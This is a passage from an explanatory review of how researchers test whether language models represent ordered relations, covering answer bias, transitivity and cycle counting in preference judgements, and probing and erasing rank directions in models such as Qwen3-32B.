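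Psychologists measure this separation as sensitivity,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true statements that the model accepts, F is the share of false ones that it accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Model X has d′ = 1.52 and model Y has 1.05. Without its preference for "true", model X would score 78%.

The preference can also change a distance curve. If the rank reader from earlier, whose evidence at distance d is d/3 standard deviations, also has a constant bias of one standard deviation towards "true", its accuracy on true statements rises only from 91% at distance 1 to almost 100% at distance 6. On false statements, it rises from 25% to 84%. A test with only true statements would therefore show a much smaller distance effect than one with only false statements, although the model has the same ranks in both.

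The direction of the preference differs between models. Liu and colleagues found that their models tended to answer "yes", similar to what psychologists call acquiescence bias in people answering surveys. When the researchers reversed a comparison so that the right answer changed from "yes" to "no", the models more often said, wrongly, that the premises didn't determine the answer.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which summarises that result, found strong preferences for "yes" in some models and for "no" in others. Testers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each model.

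Braun also criticises an earlier test that added phrases such as "don't you agree" to its questions, because a "yes" to such a question can be ambiguous. An order test should avoid questions such as "Isn't Max taller than Zoe?" for the same reason.

One way to correct for a model's preference for one answer is calibration, where the tester estimates the preference from a prompt with no content and subtracts it. An order test can instead measure the preference from its own prompts, by averaging the log-odds of "true" for "Max is taller than Zoe" and "Zoe is taller than Max".

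### A schedule of 84 questions

One design can include all these controls. The tester assigns seven invented names to the ranks A to G at random and writes the six premises in shuffled order. Three premises say "taller" and three say "shorter", so the higher name comes first in half of them. The tester asks about each of the 21 pairs in both name orders and with both "taller" and "shorter", for a total of 84 questions. Russin and colleagues also used seven ranks but asked their small transformers 42 questions, because they tested each pair in both name orders and only one direction.

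Each question goes into a separate prompt with the same premises. If the questions shared one conversation, the model could use its earlier answers as extra premises.

The tester then makes a mirror copy by swapping "taller" and "shorter" in every premise and leaves the questions unchanged. Every correct answer changes, but every name stays in the same place, so any rule based only on the names or their positions, such as first mention, last mention or alphabetical order, scores exactly 50% on every pair.

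The table gives the expected scores of five methods on the balanced schedule. The rank reader and the chainer have the same error rates as before (σ = 3 and 90% success per step).

| Method | Neighbours (24 questions) | Novel, with an end item (36) | Novel, without one (24) | All 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match-and-copy | 100% | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| End-item rule | 67% | 100% | 50% | 76% |
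| Rank reading | 63% | 88% | 81% | 79% |
| Chaining | 95% | 84% | 88% | 88% |

The end-item rule and rank reading differ by only three points in total score, but by 31 points on the 24 questions about novel pairs without an end item. The score on those questions should be the main result, with the other columns reported beside it.

Recording log-odds as well as right answers shows why a model fails. Suppose the premises put Max above Zoe, and a model gives these log-odds for answering "Max":

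| Question | Log-odds of "Max" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who is taller, Max or Zoe? | 2.3 | Right |
| Who is taller, Zoe or Max? | 0.7 | Right |
| Who is shorter, Max or Zoe? | 1.3 | Wrong |
| Who is shorter, Zoe or Max? | −0.3 | Right |

The same kind of averaging that Fitch used separates three influences. The mean of the four numbers, 1.0, is the model's preference for the name Max. Adding the two "taller" values, subtracting the two "shorter" ones and dividing by four gives 0.5, the effect of the order. The same calculation, adding the values for questions that name Max first and subtracting those for questions that name Zoe first, gives 0.8, the effect of being named first. The order has the weakest influence of the three, yet the model answers three of the four questions correctly.

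In the mirror copy, the effect of the order should change from 0.5 to about −0.5, because the premises now put Zoe above Max. If the effect stays at 0.5, the model isn't following the premises. It may, for example, associate the name Max with tall people.

One list is far too few. With 50 lists, each with new names and newly shuffled premises, the original and mirror copies make 8,400 questions. B and F, the only pair at distance 4 without an end item, account for 400 of them. At 80% accuracy on that pair, the standard error is two percentage points if all 400 answers are independent. But the eight questions from one list share their names and nearly all their text. If the model always gets all eight right or all eight wrong, there are only 50 independent results and the standard error is almost six points. Resampling whole lists, rather than single questions, accounts for this dependence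 and gives an estimate between these two values.

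## Judgements with no correct order: counting cycles

In the tests described so far, either the premises or the real world fixed the order, so a tester could count right answers. Questions such as "Which joke is funnier?" and "Which of these acts is morally worse?" have no agreed answers, but a tester can still collect a model's choice for every pair of items and check whether a single order fits all the choices. No order fits if the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

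Passing this check is weaker evidence than passing the earlier tests, because the order that fits choices without cycles may have nothing to do with humour or morality.

### How many cycles to expect

Three items make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns of choices. Six of them match the six ways to order three items. The other two are cycles, one running A over B over C over A and the other running backwards. A judge that tosses a fair coin for each pair therefore turns a given triple into a cycle a quarter of the time. With n items, the expected number of cycles is

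n(n − 1)(n − 2)/24.

Nobody has to inspect the triples one by one. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

In a perfect order of seven items, the numbers of wins are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding up w(w − 1)/2 for each item, where w is its number of wins, gives 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 35. This equals the number of triples, so there are no cycles. If every item wins three of its six comparisons, the sum is 21 and there are 35 − 21 = 14 cycles, the most possible with seven items. For n items, the maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even.

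| Items | Triples | Average cycles, coin tosses | Maximum cycles | Chance that coin tosses give no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 14 | 0.24% |

Short lists prove little, since a coin-tosser avoids cycles among four items more than a third of the time.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, compare lists of different lengths using the coefficient of consistency, ζ, a measure from 1940. It equals 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the maximum possible, so it is 1 for a perfect order. If coin tosses decide every comparison, ζ averages 0.375 for seven items and about 0.09 for 30, so a ζ of 0.4 is barely above chance for seven items but far above it for 30.

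Counting cycles also misses some mistakes. Suppose a judge knows the order A to G but reverses one pair. Reversing A and G creates five cycles, one with each item between them, but reversing C and D creates none, because the choices still fit an order with C and D swapped. In general, reversing one pair d positions apart creates d − 1 cycles. A judge that reads ranks noisily mostly reverses close pairs, so it can make many errors but few cycles.

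### Choices that vary from one trial to the next

A model may choose A over B on 70% of trials and B on the rest. Let P(A, B) be the probability that it picks A. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that the majority choices across pairs form no cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that, when the model usually chooses A over B and B over C, P(A, C), the probability of choosing A over C, is at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). This resembles a distance effect, because the model must choose between A and C, the pair furthest apart, at least as consistently as within the two closer pairs.

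The rank reader with σ = 3 meets both the weak and strong conditions, scoring 63% on each neighbouring pair and 75% on the wider one. The chainer that succeeds on 90% of steps scores 95% on each neighbouring pair and 90.5% on the wider one, so it meets the weak condition but breaks the strong one. Its answers still follow a single order, so breaking the strong condition doesn't show that a model has no order.

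In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on jokes, a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair in four wordings and both presentation orders, with random labels for the options. The models violated strong transitivity more often than a single ordering of the items plus independent noise would produce, even within a single wording and presentation order.

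The comparison rules out a single order only if the noise is of that kind, and a chainer's noise isn't. But some violations were more serious. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A chainer that follows one order wouldn't favour a full cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the model switches between several orders. Suppose it uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each. These majorities form a cycle even though every answer follows one of the three orders. The political theorist Condorcet described the same paradox in voting.

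A statistical model with several orders often predicted the choices better than a model with one. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fitted model had only one order, so switching between orders can't explain the violations there. For OLMo 3 7B, the fit gave almost five orders of city population, a task with one correct order. This estimate deserves little weight, because the researchers found in tests on simulated data that their method becomes less reliable at five orders.

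### Judges with an order but the wrong attribute

Suppose a tester shows each pair of seven acts once, with the names in alphabetical order, and asks which is worse. A judge that always picks the first-named act rates cheating worse than lying and lying worse than stealing. Its choices contain no cycles, and its ζ is 1, because they follow alphabetical order.

| Judge | Each pair once, alphabetical | Each pair once, random name first | Each pair in both orders |
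|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first-named item | 0 cycles | 8.75 on average | Tie on every pair |
| Picks the more familiar item | 0 cycles | 0 cycles | 0 cycles |
| Ranks by the attribute, without error | 0 cycles | 0 cycles | 0 cycles |

Balanced presentation exposes the first judge, but only a second attribute that ranks the items differently can expose the second.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had older language models compare the quality of chatbot answers, and its baseline recorded a tie whenever the two presentation orders gave different results. Most of the violations of transitivity it found came from ties, where A ties with B and B with C, but A and C don't tie. This pattern is compatible with a single order. For example, a judge who can't see height differences below half a centimetre would produce it when comparing people of 170.0, 170.4 and 170.8 cm. Testers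 should therefore count such cases separately from true cycles.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for an order among seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty. Each question described two acts in a sentence each, such as a woman throwing her cat across a room and a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon, and asked which was morally worse. The researchers divided the acts by severity into six groups, each with one act per principle, and showed every pair within a group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models.

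The models had to answer "1" or "2" without reasoning first, and the researchers measured the probabilities of those two tokens. They tested each presentation order separately, so each pair appeared in only one order within a set. With this design, a bias towards one answer position can look like an ordering of the items.

Of the 60 sets, 36 met weak stochastic transitivity. Only 8 had an order that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair. Thirteen sets passed a test of whether the model could have been drawing from a mixture of orders.

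The models' choices were far from random, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. Random choices would be free of cycles in only about one set in 400. The cyclic triples that the researchers list for the 24 failing sets total 39, whereas coin tosses would produce about 525 across all 60 sets. Fifteen of the failing sets had a single cyclic triple, which one reversed pair at distance 2 could cause.

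These judgements may not have been about morality. Swapping the two acts in every question changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity set. That count treats a swap of two neighbouring principles the same as a complete reversal of the ranking. The listed rankings allow a finer comparison for the 14 combinations that had no cycles in either presentation order.

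| Model | Severity sets with a ranking in both presentation orders | Pairs reversed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 and 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18 and 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

If swapping the positions of two acts changes which one wins, the model chose the same numbered position both times. Gemini, Grok and Llama did this on nearly every pair in these sets, yet their choices formed no cycles. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ranked the acts in almost the same order after the swap, so the sets that passed the cycle test include two very different kinds of behaviour.

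Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a ranking without cycles, with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an artefact of averaging because, they report, the averaged rankings matched none from the individual sets. In their own listing, however, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both presentations of the fourth severity set.

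Averaging over both presentation orders also cancels any habit of choosing by position, so the averaged ranking may contain real information, though not necessarily about principles. The models may simply have picked the worse act. In human ratings of how wrong each act was, the physical-care act scored higher than the loyalty act in every set. The averaged ranking that GPT-5.2 and Gemini share agrees with the average human ratings on 18 of the 21 pairs. Matching the acts more closely for severity would distinguish a ranking of principles from a ranking of severity.

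### Whether fewer cycles mean a better ranking

A judge could invent a new random order on each run and answer every question from it. It would never produce a cycle, but rankings from two runs would agree only by chance. Pokharel and colleagues use this example to argue that a tester needs to measure both ζ within a run and agreement between runs. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently.

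They used a simulation to test whether ζ is linked to accuracy. Items had equally spaced scores, and the simulated judge was more likely to choose correctly when two items were further apart. For lists of 20, 50 and 100 items, rankings built from choices with a higher ζ were closer to the true order. However, the simulated judge always used the correct order, and only its noise level varied. A judge that ranked patients alphabetically would have a ζ of 1 and an accuracy near chance, so the simulation supports using ζ as a measure of accuracy only when the judge is already known to rank by the right attribute.

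The researchers then asked three small language models to compare real cases from records of people seeking housing and patients arriving at an emergency department. They randomised the order of the two cases in each comparison, so a habit of favouring one position would tend to create cycles instead of hiding them. Between about 2% and 5% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

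Llama-3-8B had the highest ζ on all four datasets, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest agreement between runs. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the two measures can rank different models first. This is clear on the families dataset, where Llama had a ζ of 0.87 and agreement of 0.88, while Qwen had a ζ of 0.79 and agreement of 0.93. But on the data for young people and for patients, the two models' agreement differed by less than 0.003, and each agreement figure compares only two runs.

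They also conclude that the models' errors don't depend on how far apart two cases are in priority, but their evidence doesn't support this. The share of cyclic triples stayed the same as they increased the number of cases, while in the simulation it falls quickly. But they formed the smaller lists by sampling cases at random from the full one, and a random sample has the same share of cyclic triples on average, whatever causes the errors. In the simulation, a longer list covers a wider range of scores, so more of its pairs are easy. Checking whether the cycles occur mainly among cases with similar priority would show whether the errors depend on distance.

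### Numbers, baby names and invented cities

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models which they preferred in pairs of numbers, first names or invented cities. They worded the question 50 ways and presented each pair in both orders. The models chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of pairs and tended to prefer names popular among babies born in 2020. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time.

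The researchers checked these tendencies against 25,000 random rankings, which showed how often a feature such as "larger" would win if the model followed an unrelated order. They also built pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the others. The results were close to the predictions from the original comparisons, so the preference for larger numbers, for example, isn't just a by-product of their larger digits.

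Their main experiment can't yield a cyclic triple, because it arranged about 200 items in a ring and compared each only with its two neighbours. To measure consistency, they used an earlier dataset that included every pair in both orders. They looked for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices and reported the share of choices that contradict it. A judge that always picked the item shown first would contradict any ranking half the time, because each pair appears in both orders.

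Deciding each question by a vote across the 50 wordings left 17% of choices in contradiction for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names. The share varied far more between individual wordings. It was a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and 0.2%, almost a perfect order, for "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?"

Blumer and colleagues explain that a model asked what to "put first" sorts numbers in numerical order, and names and cities alphabetically. A tester who chose the wording with the fewest contradictions would pick "put first" and measure how well the model sorts numbers instead of which numbers it prefers.

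## From answers to internal states

A table of stored pairs could produce answers that contain no cycles, change when the attribute changes and stay the same under every rewording. To conclude that a model holds an order, a researcher therefore has to find a position for each item inside the network and show that the model uses those positions to answer.

Evidence for an ordered representation can come from finding a line in the network's internal states along which the items fall in order. The evidence is stronger if an item's position on the line predicts the model's answers, including the wrong ones. It is strongest if changing the positions changes the answers to match.

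### Finding a line

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, each hidden state has 1,536 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 1,536-dimensional space. A researcher can look for a direction in that space along which the items fall in order.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. It doesn't use the items' ranks, so it can't force the items into order. A linear probe uses the ranks to choose a weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to each item's rank.

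With ten items and 1,536 weights, a probe can reproduce any ranking exactly, including a random one. The probe therefore has to predict items that it wasn't fitted to. In leave-one-out testing, the researcher fits the probe to nine of the ten items, predicts the rank of the tenth, and repeats this for every item. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(rank − predicted rank)² / Σ(rank − average rank)².

A perfect probe scores 1. One that learned nothing and always guessed the average rank of the other nine items would score −0.23.

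Singh applied both methods to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a set of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The model received each item alone, with no question. Position on the second principal component correlated with rank at 0.41 for the months and about 0.81 for the digits. The result for sizes is unclear, because Singh ranks them below the digits in one passage and above them in another.

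When comparing layers, Singh used the best correlation among the first three components, because a model that stores many other features may not put the order on its leading component. This is reasonable, but it makes a high correlation more likely by chance. If the components were unrelated to the calendar, a single one would still reach a correlation of 0.41 in either direction about 19% of the time, and the best of three would do so nearly half the time, so the months result is weak evidence of any order. For ten digits, the best of three would reach 0.81 just over 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

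Singh attributes the weak result for months to the calendar being a cycle, which a straight line cannot represent. But a circle would usually give a stronger correlation than the one observed. If the months sat evenly around a circle in the first two components, the better of the two would correlate with calendar order at between 0.56 and 0.79, depending on the circle's rotation. A more direct test would be to measure whether December lies as close to January as to November.

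The digit probe's leave-one-out score fell below zero in the middle layers. Singh attributes this to the digit 0, which lies far from the others, perhaps because people use it so differently. With only ten digits, one outlier can determine the result.

Singh also compared the probes' directions for the three lists. The cosine between any two was below 0.2 in absolute value at every layer, so they were at least 78° apart. Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order. This may be right, but ten or twelve items are too few to determine a direction in 1,536 dimensions. Many different probes fit the same ten digits, and which one the fitting procedure picks depends partly on quirks of those digits. Two such probes could be nearly at right angles even if the model had one shared axis.

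### Number lines

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about different tasks, such as counting ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparing, adding and naming odd numbers. They used four language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

The numbers kept nearly the same arrangement from task to task. To measure this, the researchers shifted, rotated and scaled one task's nine points to match another's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled which number each point represented.

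In the mathematical Qwen model, however, the arrangement lay along different directions in different tasks. The main components from one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variance in another. Unrelated properties also had separate directions, with the direction for odd and even nearly perpendicular (88.8°) to the direction for size.

This complicates Singh's result, because a probe fitted to isolated digits may find a direction that isn't used in comparing two numbers, even if the model arranges the numbers the same way in both cases. To search fairly for the line, researchers should record the model's internal states while it answers the kind of question whose answers they want to explain.

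A line can also keep the order of numbers without keeping their spacing. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models compress large numbers, as people are thought to do on a mental number line where 1 and 2 lie further apart than 8 and 9. They gave six models copying prompts, such as "5=5, 99=99, 1003=1003, 12=", and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. The numbers came from the range 1 to 20 and from blocks around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten.

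They measured order with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when the numbers fall along the line in the correct order. They measured spacing by the ratio of each gap between blocks to the gap before it. This ratio is 10 on an ordinary number line, where the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000, and 1 on a logarithmic line, where the gaps are equal.

To find the line, they used PCA and partial least squares (PLS), which identifies the direction that varies most closely with a target the researcher supplies, here the numbers themselves. As a control, they used random strings of letters matched to the numbers in length.

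| Model | Order of numbers (PCA) | Order of letter strings (PCA) | Gap ratio for numbers (PCA) | Gap ratio for numbers (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

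A line could reach the high order scores found in five of the six models without ordering individual numbers. If it put the blocks in the right order but scrambled the numbers within each block, ρ would be 0.94 with four blocks and 0.96 with five. The line might therefore reflect little more than a number's length. The letter strings, whose order depends mainly on their length, scored 0.89 in Pythia and Mistral. With PLS, they scored between 0.81 and 0.93 in all six models.

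The measured spacing depends on the method. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression, because most of the PLS ratios are well above 1. But a linear scale would give a ratio of 10, so a ratio of 2 is still strong compression, with position growing roughly as the number raised to the power 0.3. PLS may also find wider gaps at the top because it is fitted to the raw numbers. The largest block therefore dominates the fit, which favours a direction that sets that block apart. Mistral's ratio of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28, so it is weak evidence for or against compression.

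Lines also appear for quantities other than numbers. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined four ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, the row or column of a table entry, and the number of digits in a number. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens with the same value, such as "column 3", and then ran PCA on the averages.

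One component accounted for more than 90% of the variance for bracket depth and table columns. Indentation needed two or three components in the Gemma models. Numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order, although probes could partly recover their size. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a clean line forms when the model can get the value from the token itself rather than inferring it from the surrounding text.

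Their numbers came from web pages, which may explain the difference from the copying prompts. Four-digit numbers in ordinary text are often years, so the average state for such numbers may reflect dates as much as size. The bracket probes scored at least 99% on the brackets they were fitted to but only 53% to 57% on new ones, which suggests that they had learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth.

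### Whether the positions predict the answers

If a model uses a line in its internal states to compare items, their positions on that line should predict its mistakes. Suppose a probe for population places Belgium slightly above the Netherlands, which actually has more people, and places Ukraine well above both. A model that uses this line to compare populations should tend to answer that Belgium has more people than the Netherlands, and should be more confident that Ukraine has more people than either.

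Comparing pairs at the same symbolic distance is a better way to test whether the gap between items on the line is linked to the model's confidence. If gap and confidence are linked, the model should be unusually confident about neighbours with an unusually wide gap between them. Singh found that both grow with symbolic distance in small transformers, but each could grow for a different reason.

The studies of number lines don't compare models' answers with their internal states. Singh recorded no answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hu and colleagues used the similarity between two numbers' states as a stand-in for the time a person would take to compare them, so the distance effect they report is in the geometry of the states, not in the models' answers.

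Even if the model's answers closely match an internal axis, both could have a common cause. An axis that seems to represent population could partly represent how familiar each country is, and familiarity can influence the answers by another route. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the axis at all.

### A readable order that the model doesn't use

Finding an item's rank in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses the rank to compare items, because the state contains a lot of information that the model doesn't need for a given answer. For example, a probe might be able to read the first letter of a country's name from the same state that contains its population, but that wouldn't show that the model compares populations alphabetically.

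*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a mismatch between the layers where magnitude was most clearly ordered and the layers that affected the model's answers. The researchers moved the hidden states along the direction for magnitude and measured how much the model's answer to a comparison changed. At layer 5, where the geometry was only moderately ordered, this changed the answer's probability by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.007 for a random direction. Larger movements had larger effects, in the expected direction. The late layers had clearer geometry, but moving their states made no real difference to the comparison.

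An effect of 2.8 percentage points is too small to show that the direction at layer 5 accounts for most of the comparison. But the result does undermine a common way of choosing which layer to analyse. AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the layer where the main components explained the most variance, and the model may not use that layer to compare numbers.

Bassi and Tomar changed the hidden states by replacing each token's position along the three main directions with that of a token with a different value. For example, they gave a token in column 3 the position of one in column 5. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced the accuracy of a probe for indentation from 90% to 38%. Making the same replacement along three random directions left the accuracy almost unchanged.

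This shows that the information about indentation is concentrated in those directions. It doesn't show that the model uses those directions because, as the researchers acknowledge, they measured the probe's answers, not the model's. The result was also almost guaranteed, since they chose the directions that best separate the values and then tested a probe that has to separate the values. They report that the drop was always more than 28 times the drop for random directions, but their figures for numbers in Qwen3-4B are 22.2 and 3.1, a ratio of about 7.

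*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives better evidence that a model uses an ordered representation to compare numbers. It reports that a Qwen model's numbers lie on a curve, but that the model compares them using straight directions, which have a causal role in its answers. These findings are compatible because points along a gentle arc keep their order when projected onto a straight axis. So a curve in a PCA plot doesn't rule out a model that reads positions along a line.

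### Erasing the rank direction in Qwen3-32B

Russin and colleagues removed the ranks stored in a large model to test whether the model uses them. They studied Qwen3-32B, one of the 22 models from their distance tests, on three familiar attributes, the populations of countries, cities and US states. To find the direction for each attribute, they used every item that met their limit on Wikipedia page views (123 countries and 48 cities) and all 50 states, far more than the ten digits in the earlier study. At every layer, the direction put held-out pairs of items in the correct order more often than chance.

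To alter an item's rank, they changed its hidden state h to

h′ = h + (g − 1)·a·v,

where v is the rank direction, a is the item's position along it measured from the average, and g is a number that the researchers set. With g = 1, nothing changes. With g = 0, every item moves to the average position, so the rank disappears. With g = −1, the order turns upside down. They chose v so that after erasure no linear probe fitted to the same states could do better than guess the average rank.

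They made this change at the last token of every mention of an item, in the token embeddings and after each of the 64 layers, so that a later layer could not restore the rank. The change also covered the model's own reasoning and final answer.

Erasing the rank direction made the model less accurate when it answered directly about familiar items, and removed most of the distance effect for US states. The erasure didn't harm the model's answers when it first reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens, whether the premises reversed a familiar order or gave the heights of invented people. The model could therefore still recognise the items and follow the premises without the stored ranks.

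The researchers then disabled attention heads instead of intervening on the ranks. At the points where the model's reasoning combined two premises into a new comparison, they measured how strongly each head attended to the premises about the same items. They disabled the 32 highest-scoring heads out of 4,096 by replacing each head's output with its average, so it no longer carried information about the particular prompt. Accuracy after reasoning fell, but direct answers about familiar items hardly changed.

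| Change to Qwen3-32B | Familiar items, direct answer | New or reversed orders, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Lower | Unaffected |
| Erase a random direction | Little change | Little change |
| Disable 32 premise-reading heads | Little change | Lower |
| Disable 32 random heads | Little change | Little change |

Erasing ranks harmed direct answers more than reasoned ones, but disabling heads harmed the reasoned answers and spared the direct ones, so the greater fragility of direct answers can't explain both results. The same pattern held for countries, cities and states. Russin and colleagues compare it with results from neuroscience, where damage to the hippocampus impaired rats' inferences about learned relations and damage to the prefrontal cortex left patients unable to order names from scrambled premises.

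The evidence is still limited. Each accuracy figure generally comes from 90 questions at distances 2 to 6, which gives a standard error of four to five percentage points. The control for the heads used only one random set, because the model would have had to write all its reasoning again for each new set. The choice to disable 32 heads was also based on earlier results with the model, in which disabling 16 impaired reasoning only for US states.

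Erasing a random direction in the hidden state is a weak control for erasing the population-rank direction, because a random direction probably carries little that matters to any question about countries. The population-rank direction may also carry familiarity, wealth or other properties that correlate with population. Erasing a direction for how often text mentions each country would be a stronger control. If that harmed the answers as much, the effect wouldn't be specific to the population-rank direction.

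All three attributes were populations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still compare countries by area if the direction for population were erased. It should be able to if each attribute has its own axis.

### Turning the order upside down

If a model answers only by comparing positions on an internal line, it should fail when the researcher removes the line. Inverting the line should reverse the model's answers, most reliably for distant pairs.

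Russin and colleagues inverted the rank direction in small transformers, which pushed accuracy on the familiar order below chance and reversed the distance effect. They also wrote a new, unrelated order onto the direction, and the networks' direct answers increasingly followed it. After eight reasoning steps, the answers no longer agreed with the new order more often than chance.

In Qwen3-32B, inverting the direction didn't push accuracy below chance or reverse the distance effect. Writing an unrelated order moved the model's direct answers only slightly towards that order. The researchers tested the written order with reversed premises in the prompt, which may have competed with it. This explanation doesn't apply to the inversion, because they tested that on familiar items without relevant premises.

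One explanation is that the model has other sources of evidence, such as a remembered population figure or a fact about the pair. The table shows what the rank reader with σ = 3 would score in two cases, from distance 2 to distance 6. In the second, half of the evidence comes from the line and half from a source the researchers didn't alter.

| Source of the evidence | Intact | Line erased | Line inverted |
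|---|---|---|---|
| The line alone | 75% to 98% | 50% | 25% to 2% |
| Half from the line, half from elsewhere | 75% to 98% | 63% to 84% | 50% |

Qwen3-32B doesn't fully fit either row. Inverting the line didn't make the model do worse than chance, as in the second row, but erasing the line removed most of the distance effect, as in the first. The second row could still apply, because the test for US states has only six questions at distance 6, too few to show reliably whether a weaker rise remains.

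The inverted states may also be unlike any that occurred in training. After inversion, the model's internal representation of California has the rank of a small US state but keeps everything else the model associates with California. Later layers may not treat this as a small California. Russin and colleagues favour a similar reading, in which any conflict pushes the large model towards guessing rather than towards a particular wrong answer.

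Interventions can also wrongly suggest that a model uses part of its hidden state. Bassi and Tomar cite a 2024 warning by Makelov and colleagues that replacing part of a hidden state can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which changes the answers even though the model ordinarily ignores that part. Erasure is probably less prone to this problem than inversion or writing, because it moves every item to the average instead of giving it a new value.

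The erasure result is therefore good evidence that Qwen3-32B's direct answers about population depend on a direction that encodes rank. It is weaker evidence that the model answers by comparing two positions along that direction, because a model that did only that should have reversed its answers when the researchers reversed the direction.
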